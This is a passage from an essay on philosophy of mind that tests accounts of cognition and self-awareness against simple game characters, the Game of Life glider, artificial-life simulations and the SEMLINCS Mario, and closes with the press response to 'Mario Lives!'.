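The second criterion comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who used the term "essential variables" for quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for a system to keep existing. The third criterion excludes mere traces, such as the bend in a branch. The bend is a record of the force that caused it, but Šekrst does not count it as memory because it plays no part in keeping the tree alive.

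In one experiment that Šekrst describes, a wood-decaying fungus grew from one block of wood across soil to another. The researchers then moved the first block to fresh soil, and more of the new growth came from the side that had faced the second block. The fungus may have remembered where the food was, but, as Šekrst acknowledges, that side may just have had more living material left on it. The result has not yet been independently replicated. That alternative explanation is less of a problem for an experiment with heat, in which researchers warmed 19 species of soil fungus to 35 °C and later to 40 °C. In eight of the species, the first warming improved growth during the second.

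Whether a program could ever meet the four criteria depends on how one reads the second. Šekrst says that systems of Ashby's kind need not be alive, and offers a framework that applies to any material, but also describes this regulation as "intrinsic to living systems". If the criterion requires a living system, it excludes every program, whatever its code does. Otherwise, a program needs only a real essential variable to meet it, and many game characters appear to have one.

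### Hit points

The Chaser's hit points look much like an essential variable, because they must stay above zero and it retreats when they run low. The best argument against cognition in game characters is that this resemblance is superficial and nothing is at stake for the Chaser.

When the Chaser has no hit points left, a rule removes it from the screen, but the program and the computer keep running. If a programmer deleted that rule, the Chaser would continue to flee even with −5 hit points. Deleting a rule can't save a starving bacterium, because it dies when the processes that make it up stop, and no separate rule is involved.

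In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul call a limit extrinsic if someone imposes it from outside and intrinsic if it arises from the system's own organisation. A scientist who declares a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a chosen level has imposed an extrinsic limit. They note that most artificial life research does this because it is practical. The Chaser's hit points are also an extrinsic limit.

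The argument that the computer keeps running when the guard dies is weaker than it looks, because a bacterium's atoms and the laws of chemistry also persist when the bacterium dies. If a character is a pattern inside the game, the relevant question is what happens to the pattern, not the computer. The better objection is that the Chaser's existence never depended on anything it did. The program stores its position and draws it on the screen whether it flees, fights or stands still, until a rule removes it.

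### A pattern that has to remake itself

Some patterns in a computer do depend on their own activity to persist. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The program has no code specifically for gliders, and the pattern persists only because its cells switch one another on and off in the right order.

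Beer therefore treats the glider as a toy model of an autopoietic system, with the ring of "off" cells around it as its boundary. The 24 cells just outside that ring can be on or off in 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 combinations. Beer tried every combination on each of the glider's two basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket, to see whether a glider was still there one step later.

| Shape | Combinations it survives | Combinations that destroy it |
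|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 72,440 | 99.57% |
| Rocket | 22,496 | 99.87% |

The survivable combinations fall into six classes, according to how they change the glider. Some have no effect on it, while others turn it or reverse its direction. One class turns a wedge but destroys any rocket. A glider that survives one step may not last long. When Beer let the surroundings of a wedge develop by the game's rules, only 2,241 of the 72,440 combinations left a glider after more than ten steps.

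On Maturana and Varela's definition, these six classes are everything a glider can know about its immediate surroundings. Beer argues that the classes also show what is "good" or "bad" for the glider, and that these categories did not exist in the grid until there was a glider. Conway's rules don't specify when a glider should die, so this limit, unlike hit points, follows from how the pattern is put together. Beer and colleagues later derived it from a network of 352 small, interdependent processes within the glider. They concede that an observer still has some choice, since one could also count a glider as surviving if it falls apart and immediately re-forms.

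Di Paolo objects that a system that merely produces itself either survives or is destroyed, so nothing can be better or worse for it while it lives. In his view, cognition requires a system to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its own viability. Beer replies that a glider's present state affects what it can survive next, so some states are better for it than others even while it lives. That is true, but the glider does not regulate itself in response to these differences. Undisturbed, it alternates between wedge and rocket at every step, and it does not stay a wedge when something threatens it. A bacterium cannot measure how close it is to death either, but it moves toward sugar, which is a good enough guide to staying alive.

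So the Chaser fails because the quantity it acts to protect has no real bearing on its existence. The glider does have a real limit, but it fails because it does nothing to avoid it.

### Characters with a chemistry

The 1996 game Creatures simulates living things in much more detail than hit points do. *Creatures*, a 1997 paper by its makers Stephen Grand, Dave Cliff and Anil Malhotra, describes the design. The characters are virtual pets, each with a neural network, a web of simple connected units that links its senses to its movements and selects its actions. Each also has a simulated biochemistry, with a simple energy metabolism and "hormones" that alter how the network behaves. The network learns during the creature's life and can learn a simple language of verbs and objects. Genes specify both the network and the biochemistry, and creatures pass them on with variations through sexual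 reproduction, so a population can evolve.

The makers claimed that real biological systems had strongly inspired this architecture, and they presented the game as a chance for the public to engage with artificial life. Such a creature has a better claim to cognition than the Chaser on nearly every criterion in this section, because its internal state affects all its behaviour, not just one switch, and it learns from what happens to it.

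Even so, the creature's metabolism does not keep it in existence. The simulated chemicals are numbers that affect other numbers, and the computer stores a starving creature's neural network as well as a well-fed one's. If the creature dies of hunger, it is because the program links low energy to death.

Barandiaran and Moreno, like Searle, deny that evolutionary selection alone can give a system a purpose, even if creatures that die before breeding leave no descendants, whatever their designers wanted. If people kept choosing cars of a certain colour, that would not give a car the purpose of pleasing its owner. Barandiaran and Moreno want to know how a trait helps to keep the particular system that has it going.

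### Is simulated self-maintenance real?

The glider is a harder case than either game because it really is a pattern that remakes itself. Someone could still say that it only simulates self-maintenance, just as a simulated stomach doesn't digest any food.

The best reply is that a glider, unlike a simulated stomach, is not a simulation of something else. It is a pattern on a grid, and it persists as that pattern through its own activity. Anyone who defines self-maintenance as a form of organisation, as Maturana and Varela did, should accept it wherever that organisation occurs.

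The best argument on the other side is that the computer maintains the glider. A memory chip holds the state of every cell on the grid, mains electricity keeps the chip running, and the glider contributes to neither. The processor also updates the empty parts of the grid exactly as it updates the part containing the glider. A living cell, by contrast, has to take in energy and raw materials and use them to build its own molecules. Dorin (1996), in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*, accepts chemical autopoiesis in physical space as both necessary and sufficient for life. By that criterion, a glider is not alive, however well its pattern holds together.

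Defenders of the glider can answer that it depends on the chip as a cell depends on its atoms. Farnsworth points out that an autopoietic system normally assembles its parts from simpler molecules and does not make the atoms. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a bacterium starves in empty water, while a glider in an empty grid continues forever without needing anything.

Enactivists, who developed Maturana and Varela's ideas into a general theory of mind, use the word "precariousness" for the way a living thing is always at risk of ceasing to exist. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, using the glider to illustrate them. The glider is fragile because its pattern can break up into ordinary cells. But it doesn't need to find energy, whereas the bacterium's search matters to it only because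 it needs food.

A pattern in software can therefore really maintain itself. Anyone who wants to exclude all programs must also claim that only a physical struggle for energy and materials counts. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) restricts "cognition proper" to living systems, on the grounds that non-living matter lacks self-maintenance and norms of its own. This reason is not quite enough, because the glider has a little of both and is not alive.

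### Oil droplets

Having a physical body doesn't settle whether a system has cognition either. Researchers can make oil droplets that propel themselves through a liquid, and some follow chemical gradients much as *E. coli* does. Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, remark that an observer who didn't know what the droplets were might think they were looking for food or avoiding harm.

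They judge the droplets by a biological idea of cognition, as something that helps an organism meet its survival needs. Neither the droplets' organisation nor their behaviour meets that standard. The droplets are as physical as any bacterium and have real chemistry, but that does not give them cognition.

The philosopher Patrick McGivern argues that this leads to a dilemma. On one influential account, a very simple, or minimal, model explains something only if it shares its essential features. A minimal model of a flowing liquid, for example, works because it shares the essential features of the liquid's flow. On this account, either droplets have cognition or they are not useful as minimal models of it.

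Brancazio and Meyer answer that cognition is not that sort of phenomenon. A droplet can be useful because it shows how little a certain behaviour requires. If scientists had assumed that following a gradient requires an internal representation of the surroundings, a droplet that does so without such a representation shows that they were wrong, whether or not it has cognition. Likewise, the guard that hunts like a bacterium shows that one stored number is enough to hunt this way.

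This view risks being circular. Brancazio and Meyer criticise philosophers who build representations into the definition of cognition before investigating it. But if cognition is defined as serving an organism's needs, anything that isn't an organism is also ruled out before the investigation starts. Brancazio and Meyer describe their starting point as an approach to research, not a claim about what cognition must be. As an approach to research, it is a good reason to study bacteria but a weaker reason to deny that a program could have cognition.

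### What the guards lack

None of the four guards produces or repairs itself, so none has cognition on Maturana and Varela's view or on that of van Duijn and colleagues. The glider comes closer to qualifying, although it cannot chase anything. Šekrst's criteria were meant for organisms, but applying them to the guards shows more exactly what the guards lack.

| Guard | Regulates behaviour by feedback | Maintains its own viability | Past interactions change it | Changes in ways that anticipate the future |
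|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patroller | Barely | No | Barely | No |
| Chaser | Yes | Only if hit points count | Barely | No |
| Planner | Yes | No | Slightly | No |
| Learner | Yes | No | Yes | Arguably |

The Planner looks ahead, but always in the same way. The Learner does best on the last two criteria because it keeps the results of past runs in a table and uses them to choose moves that will help later. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) distinguish behavioural autonomy from constitutive autonomy, which concerns how a system produces and maintains itself. The Learner has a little behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy.

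A programmer could fill the remaining gap in an afternoon by combining the Learner with the Chaser. The new guard would have hit points and lose reward each time it was hit. Its table would need 200 entries instead of 100, with one set for hit points below 30 and another for 30 or more. It would learn from experience when to attack and when to keep away. If hit points counted as an essential variable, it would arguably meet all four criteria. But someone could still delete the rule about zero hit points, and the guard would carry on unharmed.

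## What behaviour can and cannot show

A player who never reduced that guard to zero hit points could not tell whether someone had deleted the rule. Two guards can behave identically for a whole game and still run on different code. On views that tie cognition to a model, a history of learning or a living body, such hidden differences can decide whether a guard has it. On the intentional stance, they matter only if they eventually change what the guard does.

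### Two sensors and two motors

Very little machinery is enough to make something look purposeful. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of imaginary carts that seem to have likes and dislikes. Gershenson, in *A Comparison of Different Cognitive Paradigms Using Simple Animats*, explains how one of the simplest works:

1. The cart has a left and a right wheel, each with its own motor, and a light sensor on each side.
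2. One wire runs from the left sensor to the right motor, and another from the right sensor to the left motor. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor turns.
3. Suppose there is a lamp ahead and to the left. If the left sensor reads 8 and the right one reads 6, the right wheel turns at speed 8 and the left wheel at speed 6, so the cart swings left, towards the lamp.
4. If it swings too far, the lamp is on its right, the left wheel speeds up and the cart swings back.

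The cart weaves toward the lamp, speeding up as it gets closer. If each wire runs to the motor on its own side instead, the cart turns away from the light. Braitenberg called the first cart aggressive and the second a coward.

Neither cart stores anything, so both are even simpler inside than the Patroller, which stores its direction. Braitenberg thought that such machines are easy to invent but hard to figure out from their behaviour, and that people who try usually guess something too complicated.

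### Triangles with motives

Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed how readily people make such guesses in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). Their film, about two and a half minutes long, shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one used almost entirely geometrical terms. Two described the shapes as birds, and nearly everyone else described them as people. When Heider and Simmel asked another 36 students what kind of person the large triangle was, most described it as aggressive.

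That the viewers largely agreed doesn't show that the triangle had motives. Heider and Simmel had moved cardboard shapes by hand and photographed them, so any purposes behind the movements belonged to the researchers.

Game characters rarely seem alive for long. According to an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, players can always tell an NPC from a character that another person controls, because the NPC repeats itself and ignores much of what happens around it. A honeybee doesn't arouse this suspicion, because it responds to every wave of the hand. The article raises the idea of a non-verbal version of Alan Turing's imitation game, which a character would pass if players could not tell from its movements whether it was an NPC. Passing would be harder than seeming alive in Heider and Simmel's film, because a player can interfere with a character and see how it responds. But the test would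 mainly measure whether the character seemed natural. If a designer made the Chaser fidget and glance around at random, it would seem more alive without deciding anything differently.

### Mario by search

Sometimes there is more behind the behaviour. Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* describes a program by Robin Baumgarten that plays a version of Super Mario. Its Mario dodges bullets, jumps over pits, throws fireballs and stomps on enemies, except those with spiky shells. Red lines on the screen show the many routes the program evaluates as Mario runs.

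All of this comes from A*, the Planner's search method. Baumgarten's program contains a copy of the game's physics, so it can calculate where each combination of buttons would take Mario. It looks for the sequence that gets him to the right-hand edge of the screen soonest and penalises any future in which he is hurt. The program has no separate rule for avoiding spikes. Mario avoids them because routes that end on a spiky shell get bad scores.

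Muehlhauser also describes the Worm, an enemy in the puzzle game MESH: Hero. The Worm looks up its own coordinates and the hero's, then moves one square closer. If something is in the way, it tries the squares on either side, and if these are blocked too, it does not move.

On an empty floor, Braitenberg's cart, the Worm and a character that uses A* would all go to their target. A long wall would make the difference obvious, because only the character using A* would plan a way round it. Behaviour can therefore reveal a good deal about the mechanism when different mechanisms would produce different behaviour.

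### Five controllers for one simulated animal

Gershenson's thesis compares five controllers for a simulated animal, or "animat". Every animat has levels of energy, hunger and thirst. It has to eat, drink from patches of rain, and avoid rocks and lightning, and it dies when its energy runs out. The controllers were:

- a list of rules, such as "if thirsty and rain is in reach, drink"
- a network of behaviours, such as "explore" and "approach food", that strengthen or suppress one another until one wins
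- a learning system that forms categories from its sensations and uses rewards to link them to actions
- a small neural network with fixed connections
- a Braitenberg design, with direct links from six sensors to two motors.

Some tests also included an animat that acted at random.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Very little food and rain | All died, and the behaviour network lasted longest |
| Plenty of food and rain | Most did well, but the learning system died while learning to avoid obstacles |
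| Alone with five food sources and five rocks | The rules lasted longest, because they allowed eating only when hunger reached 0.1 |
| Larger and smaller food at the same distance | All five chose the larger |
| Equally hungry and thirsty, with food and rain equally far away | The rules chose rain, the neural network managed both, the Braitenberg animat kept switching, and the behaviour network dithered until the rain turned into food |

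Gershenson concluded that no controller was best overall and that a programmer could patch most of the weaknesses. For example, once the Braitenberg animat also ate only when its hunger was above 0.1, it survived alone for more than 50,000 time steps, about as well as the rule-based one. Gershenson therefore argued that the cognition of a system "is independent of its implementation" and that we must judge it by performance. On this view, all five are equally cognitive because they survive about equally well. The thesis presents the simulations as an aid to thinking, not as proof.

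The test with larger and smaller food is a good reason to doubt this conclusion. All five animats chose the larger food, which an observer would naturally describe as comparing sizes, although none of them had a procedure for doing so. Gershenson explains that the choice had little to do with the controllers. The first three animats went to the nearest food, and the program measured distance from edge to edge, so the larger food counted as nearer. For the other two, larger food produced a stronger signal.

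Gershenson, in *Adaptive Development of Koncepts in Virtual Animats*, also says that anyone who opened up a cognitive system to look for its concepts would find nothing, because they are in the observer. Yet the paper's learning animat stores its "koncepts" as data structures, each with a value, an activation and a stability. Gershenson regards these only as metaphors for the concepts we see in natural systems, but anyone who opened the program would find them, and would find no such structures in the Braitenberg animat.

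### A table with all the answers

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether something is intelligent therefore depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on what it does. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine could pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because the only intelligence on display would be that of the people who wrote the conversations.

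A common reply is that nobody could build this machine, because the conversations would outnumber the particles in the universe. Anything that passes such a test must therefore work more cleverly. This is a good reason to trust long conversations as evidence, but it does not apply to the guards, whose world is small enough for such a machine to be built.

A table that replaces the Planner's search on a single map needs one move for each combination of the guard's square and the player's stored position, or 25 × 25 = 625 entries. Covering every possible arrangement of walls takes 2²⁵ times as many, about 21 billion, which would fit on a memory stick. A guard using this table still stores the place where it last saw the player, but it never searches for a route. If the Planner makes a new plan every turn and always breaks ties the same way, the two guards will make exactly the same moves, and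 no test on the grid could tell them apart, except perhaps by timing them.

By Gershenson's standard, the two guards have the same cognition. By Webb's, which requires using a model to look ahead, only the Planner has it. The difference between the guards has practical consequences. If the designers added a sixth column to the grid, the Planner would need a larger map, while the table would need billions of new entries, all worked out in advance. A defender of behaviour might answer that this is only more behaviour, in a different game. But it could be predicted from reading the code, and not from watching the guards on the old grid.

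Block's argument also applies to the Learner, because once trained, it too is a guard that looks up its moves in a table. If looking things up is never cognition, the trained Learner has none while it plays. One could reply that the Learner filled in its own table, which Dretske would think important.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for treating matching results as evidence of matching mechanisms. They are criticising claims about a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, but their reason applies generally, because many different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. They also accept that nobody can demand a perfect match of mechanisms, since only the same kind of system would match exactly. Anyone comparing mechanisms therefore has to choose a level of detail. For the Planner,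 "searches a map for a route" seems a reasonable level, and the guard with 21 billion entries doesn't search a map.

### Sorting algorithms that seem to wait

In the cases so far, looking inside a system made it seem less impressive than its behaviour had suggested. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) argue in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* that people can also underestimate a simple system because they know its code. They studied three procedures that computer science students learn for putting a list of numbers in order.

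In their version, each number, or "cell", follows its own rule instead of being moved by a central program. In bubble sort, for example, a cell compares itself with a neighbour and swaps places if the two are in the wrong order. The researchers also "froze" some cells, so that they did not move even when the rule required it.

They measured sortedness, the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell before them, with the first cell counted as correct. When sortedness fell and then rose again, they calculated what they call delayed gratification:

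delayed gratification = (rise − fall) / fall

A fall of 4 points followed by a rise of 5 gives a score of (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. In bubble sort, the average score over 100 runs was 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. A random process would also go backwards at times, so the researchers took the increase as evidence that the algorithm backtracks more when something is in its way. Insertion sort's score rose similarly, from 1.1 to 1.19, but selection sort showed no clear trend.

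The researchers also mixed cells that followed different procedures, and found that cells of the same kind tended to gather during the sorting, although no rule refers to a cell's kind. In the mixture of bubble and selection sort, the proportion of cells next to their own kind rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72. In a control where both "kinds" followed the same procedure, the peak was 0.65. The researchers suggest that the clusters may form because selection sort is more efficient, so its cells reach their places first.

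From results like these, Zhang and colleagues conclude that basic forms of intelligence can emerge without anyone coding them. By a "goal" they mean only a state that a system can, to some extent, get to even when things stand in its way, so in their sense the list has the goal of being sorted. The measurements are clear enough, but "delayed gratification" suggests more than they show. Suppose bubble sort starts with the list 2, 4, 1, 3:

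| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, which gives a delayed gratification of 1. But the number of pairs in the wrong order, including pairs that are not neighbours, falls at every step. This always happens in bubble sort, because swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order corrects that pair and leaves the order within every other pair unchanged. Frozen cells can prevent swaps, but they cannot make a swap increase this number. So whether bubble sort ever loses progress depends on how one measures it.

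A forum post by vladiim, in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, makes a different objection, partly drawn from a podcast by Brett Hall. It argues that once each number controls its own moves, the researchers are studying a group of simple agents rather than the original algorithm, and Conway's Game of Life showed decades ago that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. The objection is fair for the clusters, but the ordinary, centrally controlled versions also showed delayed gratification, so that behaviour cannot come only from turning the numbers into agents.

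When a child leaves one marshmallow uneaten to get two later, the expected reward explains the waiting. The Planner does something a little like this when it steps away from the player to get round a wall, because its search has found that the step leads to the player. A bubble-sort cell swaps because its neighbour is in the wrong place, regardless of what happens to the list afterwards. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that the algorithms have no steps for monitoring progress or dealing with a frozen cell.

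### Taking away the reward

Psychologists cannot read an animal's code, so they look for situations in which different mechanisms would make it behave differently. One of the best tests is outcome devaluation, in which the tester makes a reward less valuable and sees whether behaviour changes at once. In a 1981 experiment by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then fed some of the rats pellets away from the lever and made these rats ill with an injected drug. When these rats returned to the lever, they pressed it less, although it no longer delivered any pellets that could have taught them to stop. They seem to have combined two facts, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. After much longer training, rats in a later experiment by Adams kept pressing, as if from habit.

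The guards can take a similar test. Suppose a red flag in one corner is worth 10 points and a blue flag in the opposite corner is worth 5. The Planner also needs a list of what each flag is worth and a rule to head for the more valuable one. The Learner needs only its table, and once it has trained enough, both guards go to the red flag. The tester then makes the red flag worthless between runs.

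The Planner reads the new value, searches for a route to the blue flag and goes there on its next run. The Learner still sets off for the red flag, because its table has no entry for a flag's value. Suppose the last three moves of its usual route have entries of 8.1, 9 and 10, and all the other entries for those squares are zero. With the same learning rate and discount as before, the entries change as follows.

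| Wasted trips to the red flag | Third-last move | Next-to-last move | Last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.5 | 1.25 |

The change spreads back along the route by only one move per trip, so a guard that starts eight moves away must make eight wasted trips before the entry for its first move changes.

A tester who had never seen the code could therefore tell these two guards apart. But passing the test does not prove that a guard looks ahead. A programmer could give the Learner a second table for runs in which the red flag is worthless and train it on both kinds of run. The Learner would then switch to the blue flag at once by using the second table. The test is informative only if the subject has had no chance to practise the new situation, so the tester has to know something about the subject's history.

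### Animal tests for programs

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris and Schulz (2025) recommend using methods from animal research to study AI in general. They warn that tests designed for people can lead researchers to credit a program with too much or too little cognition, and point out that animal researchers have struggled with the same problem for decades.

The Animal-AI Environment is a virtual laboratory for such tests. A program, or a person with a keyboard, controls a small character in a walled arena and has to find "food" and avoid harmful objects within a time limit. Its main set of 900 tasks, based on research with animals, has ten levels. The tasks include finding food in the open, remembering food that has rolled out of sight and using one object to reach another.

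In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) ran four programs on all 900 tasks. Two were trained for 25 million steps each: Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings, and PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning without such a model. The third program followed a few handwritten rules, and the fourth acted at random. They then worked out where each program would have finished among the 64 places in an earlier competition.

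| Program | Place out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-v3 | 25th |
| Handwritten rules | 27th |
| Random actions | 60th |
| PPO | 61st |

Dreamer-v3 and PPO had trained on one of the three versions of every task, while the developers of the competition's entries had not seen the tasks in advance. The two best entries did better than children aged 6 to 10 at finding food in the open and about as well on preferences, but the children were significantly better overall. The programs and the children all had difficulty with the levels on hidden objects, comparing quantities and causal reasoning.

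Moving an animal test to a computer can also change what the test measures. *CheeseBench* (2026), a set of rodent tasks for language models, turns the hidden goal of one maze into a visible marker. Animals need some memory to return to a hidden goal, but a program like the Chaser could head for the marker without remembering anything.

The program with handwritten rules did surprisingly well in Animal-AI. It uses 45 rays to detect what lies ahead, heads for anything good, and tries another direction when it gets stuck. In a separate foraging task, its scores did not differ significantly from those of a version of Dreamer-v3 with 200 million learned parameters. It was also competitive on the level called "internal modelling", where the lights go out for a while, although its rules, as described, include no model of the arena. Perhaps its rays still worked in the dark. Someone who saw only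 the scores might have concluded that it remembered where the food was.

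## When a program that tracks itself counts as self-aware

Reading the code would have prevented that mistake, but code can also mislead people, because they read the names in it as well as the instructions. Muehlhauser shows this with a four-line program that sets a variable called my_pain to 0, then repeatedly adds 1 to it and prints the result in sentences like "My current pain level is 3." Muehlhauser then rewrites the program with my_pleasure in place of my_pain, and again with flibbertygibbets. All three versions perform the same operations. Without the words they print, the pain and pleasure versions would compile to the same bytecode, the lower-level code that runs.

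In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about this trap, criticizing their use of "wishful mnemonics". Ireson-Paine explains in a summary of McDermott's paper, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, that these are names that describe what a programmer wants a piece of code to do rather than what it does. A programmer who calls a procedure "understand" may start to believe that it understands. McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

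One remedy is to replace every name with a meaningless one. Once we rename my_pain to x, we can see that it only counts how many times the program has gone through its loop. That count is a fact about the program, so the program does track itself in a way, though not in the way the name "my_pain" suggests. Whether this counts as self-awareness depends on how we define the term.

### Five things people call self-awareness

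People use the word for at least five abilities:

- storing a fact about oneself, such as one's position
- using a self-model to choose, by predicting what one's own actions would lead to
- telling changes that one has caused from changes that come from outside
- representing what one knows and doesn't know
- experiencing oneself as a subject, someone to whom things happen.

The my_pain program and all four guards each store at least one fact about themselves. The Patroller stores its direction, the Chaser stores its direction and hit points, and the Planner and the Learner store which square they are on. If storing such a fact is enough for self-awareness, then a car's mileage counter is also self-aware, because it stores how far the car has traveled.

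Only the Planner has anything like a self-model. It starts its search from its own square and works out where each of its four moves would take it, so it represents itself as a point that can move in four directions. This self-model is very thin, since the same search would find a route for any character that moves the same way. The soldiers in F.E.A.R. have a slightly richer one, because they plan with a list of their own actions and a record of whether their weapon is loaded. The Chaser's hit points are not a self-model, because its program never predicts what they will be.

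None of the guards can tell the effects of its own actions from outside changes, which even a newborn baby can do to some extent. Schrodt (2016), in *Cognitive Game Characters*, notes that newborns turn and start to suck when something touches their cheek, unless it is their own hand. The usual explanation is the reafference principle, which Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950. The nervous system predicts the sensory input a movement will cause and compares it with the actual input. Any difference must have come from outside.

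A programmer could give a guard the same ability with one subtraction. Suppose the guard at (2,2) moves right and predicts that it will be at (3,2), but an explosion throws it to (3,4). The guard caused the one-column change, and subtracting the predicted position from the actual one leaves the two rows that something else caused.

Dror, Bergerbest and Salti (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*, consider this distinction a basis for having a subjective perspective. They argue that a system can store its history, adapt and predict without having a point of view. To have one, a system must also be an individual that preserves its own organisation over time, and the extra subtraction would not make the guard such an individual.

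The guards don't represent anything about their own information either. The Planner stores where it last saw the player but not how long ago, so it treats old and new sightings alike. In the Learner's table, an entry of 0 can mean that the guard has never tried a move or that it tried the move and got nothing. This is also easy to fix. If the Planner stored the time of each sighting and searched a wider area when the sighting was more than ten turns old, it would be using a record about its own information to guide what it did.

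| Guard | Stores a fact about itself | Uses a self-model to choose | Tells its own effects from outside changes | Represents what it knows | Experiences itself as a subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patroller | Yes | No | No | No | No sign of it |
| Chaser | Yes | No | No | No | No sign of it |
| Planner | Yes | Barely | No | No | No sign of it |
| Learner | Yes | No | No | No | No sign of it |

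The last column is less certain than the others because their answers come straight from the code. Muehlhauser describes a game hero that plans its moves and has a variable called SelfHealth. He grants that this might be a rudimentary form of self-modelling, but still doesn't think the hero is conscious.

### The Mario who was aware of himself

A research group at the University of Tübingen in Germany, led by the cognitive scientist Martin Butz, has built a game character with a much better claim to self-awareness. The group developed the character with students in software engineering courses from 2012, using a clone of Super Mario Bros. In January 2015 it released a video about the character, "Mario Lives!", for a competition held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. ScienceAlert quotes the narrator as saying that the character now has an awareness of both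 himself and his surroundings, "at least to a certain extent". According to Schrodt, one of the main developers, the video got a million views within days and won the competition's People's Choice Award.

The program behind this Mario is called SEMLINCS. Schrodt, Röhm and Butz, in *An Event-Schematic, Cooperative, Cognitive Architecture Plays Super Mario*, divide it into five modules:

1. The motivational system has drives to collect coins, get through the level, investigate new objects and stay healthy. The state of each drive sets how likely the program is to pick a goal that satisfies it, such as an increase in health.
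2. The schematic planner looks for a chain of events that leads to the goal, using rules that Mario has learned.
3. The movement planner works out which keys to press, with A*.
4. The learning module compares what the program predicted with what happened, and makes a new rule when something unexpected occurs.
5. The speech system turns spoken instructions into goals or facts, and turns Mario's own plans and rules into sentences.

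Each rule has a precondition, an interaction, an effect and a probability. Suppose Mario is small and his goal is to get a coin. He has learned that touching a mushroom improves his health, which makes him large, and that a large Mario who hits a question-mark block from below gets a coin seven times out of ten. The planner works back from the coin to the block and from the block to the mushroom, so Mario looks for a mushroom first. The planner searches the rules with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works like A* without the estimate of the remaining distance, and favours the interactions most likely to succeed.

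At the start of the video, Mario has no rules about Goombas. International Business Times' *Mario Lives! Nintendo icon endowed with artificial intelligence by German students* reports that when a student asks what he knows about them, he replies "I don't know anything about it". Someone then tells him to jump on one. The program's model of movement predicts the collision but not the Goomba's death, so the death counts as unexpected, and the learning module stores a rule linking it to a collision from above. When asked what he has learned, Mario says "If I jump on Goomba, then it maybe dies." Vice quotes another reply, in which the Goomba "certainly dies".

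SEMLINCS uses tags to process speech. A program from Carnegie Mellon University recognises sentences that fit a fixed grammar and converts them into tags for the actor, the interaction, the target and the effect. To make Mario speak, SEMLINCS runs a similar grammar backwards. In Schrodt's example, the tags give Mario as the actor, a question-mark block as the target and a 0.7 probability of a coin. The resulting sentence begins "If I knock my head" and says that he will "probably" get another coin. The word "I" comes from the tag that names Mario as the actor. Changing the grammar so that he said "Mario" instead would not affect how he plays.

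Mario's reports about his feelings are equally easy to explain. Butz told Science|Business that Mario's happiness goes up when he collects coins and down when he is injured. When someone tells him not to be so happy, he answers, "Somehow, I feel less happy." The instruction lowered a value in the program, which then used its grammar to generate a sentence about the change, though the word "somehow" makes him sound puzzled by it. The report is accurate, and it differs from the my_pain program's report because the value also affects what Mario does.

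McDermott's warning applies to some of the names given to Mario's drives. In the video, hunger makes Mario collect coins, but Schrodt's slides from the following year list the drive to collect coins as "wealth". The same code could control Mario under either name, though "hunger" makes him seem like an animal and "wealth" makes him seem more like a person who wants to be rich.

### What the press made of it

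Most of the press left out the qualifier "to a certain extent". In *Super Mario Comes to Life With Feelings, Thoughts*, Newcomb (2015) wrote for ABC News that the researchers had given Mario "an awareness of his environment". The Independent's *Super Mario just got smarter, but how smart?* reported that they had programmed him "to become self aware", and The Week ran the headline *'Sentient' Super Mario plays all by himself*. Schrodt quotes a website that called the researchers "naive harbingers of doom".

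George Dvorsky replied in Gizmodo's *No, This Artificially Intelligent Super Mario Is Not Self-Aware* that the project was exciting but its claims were grossly overstated. He blamed the researchers as well as the reporters, because the researchers had described Mario as "alive in his world". According to Dvorsky, "There's no one home." He argued that Mario's supposed self-awareness consists of stored knowledge and "emotive" states that run on "fancy scripts", and that the character's behaviour comes from brute-force programming.

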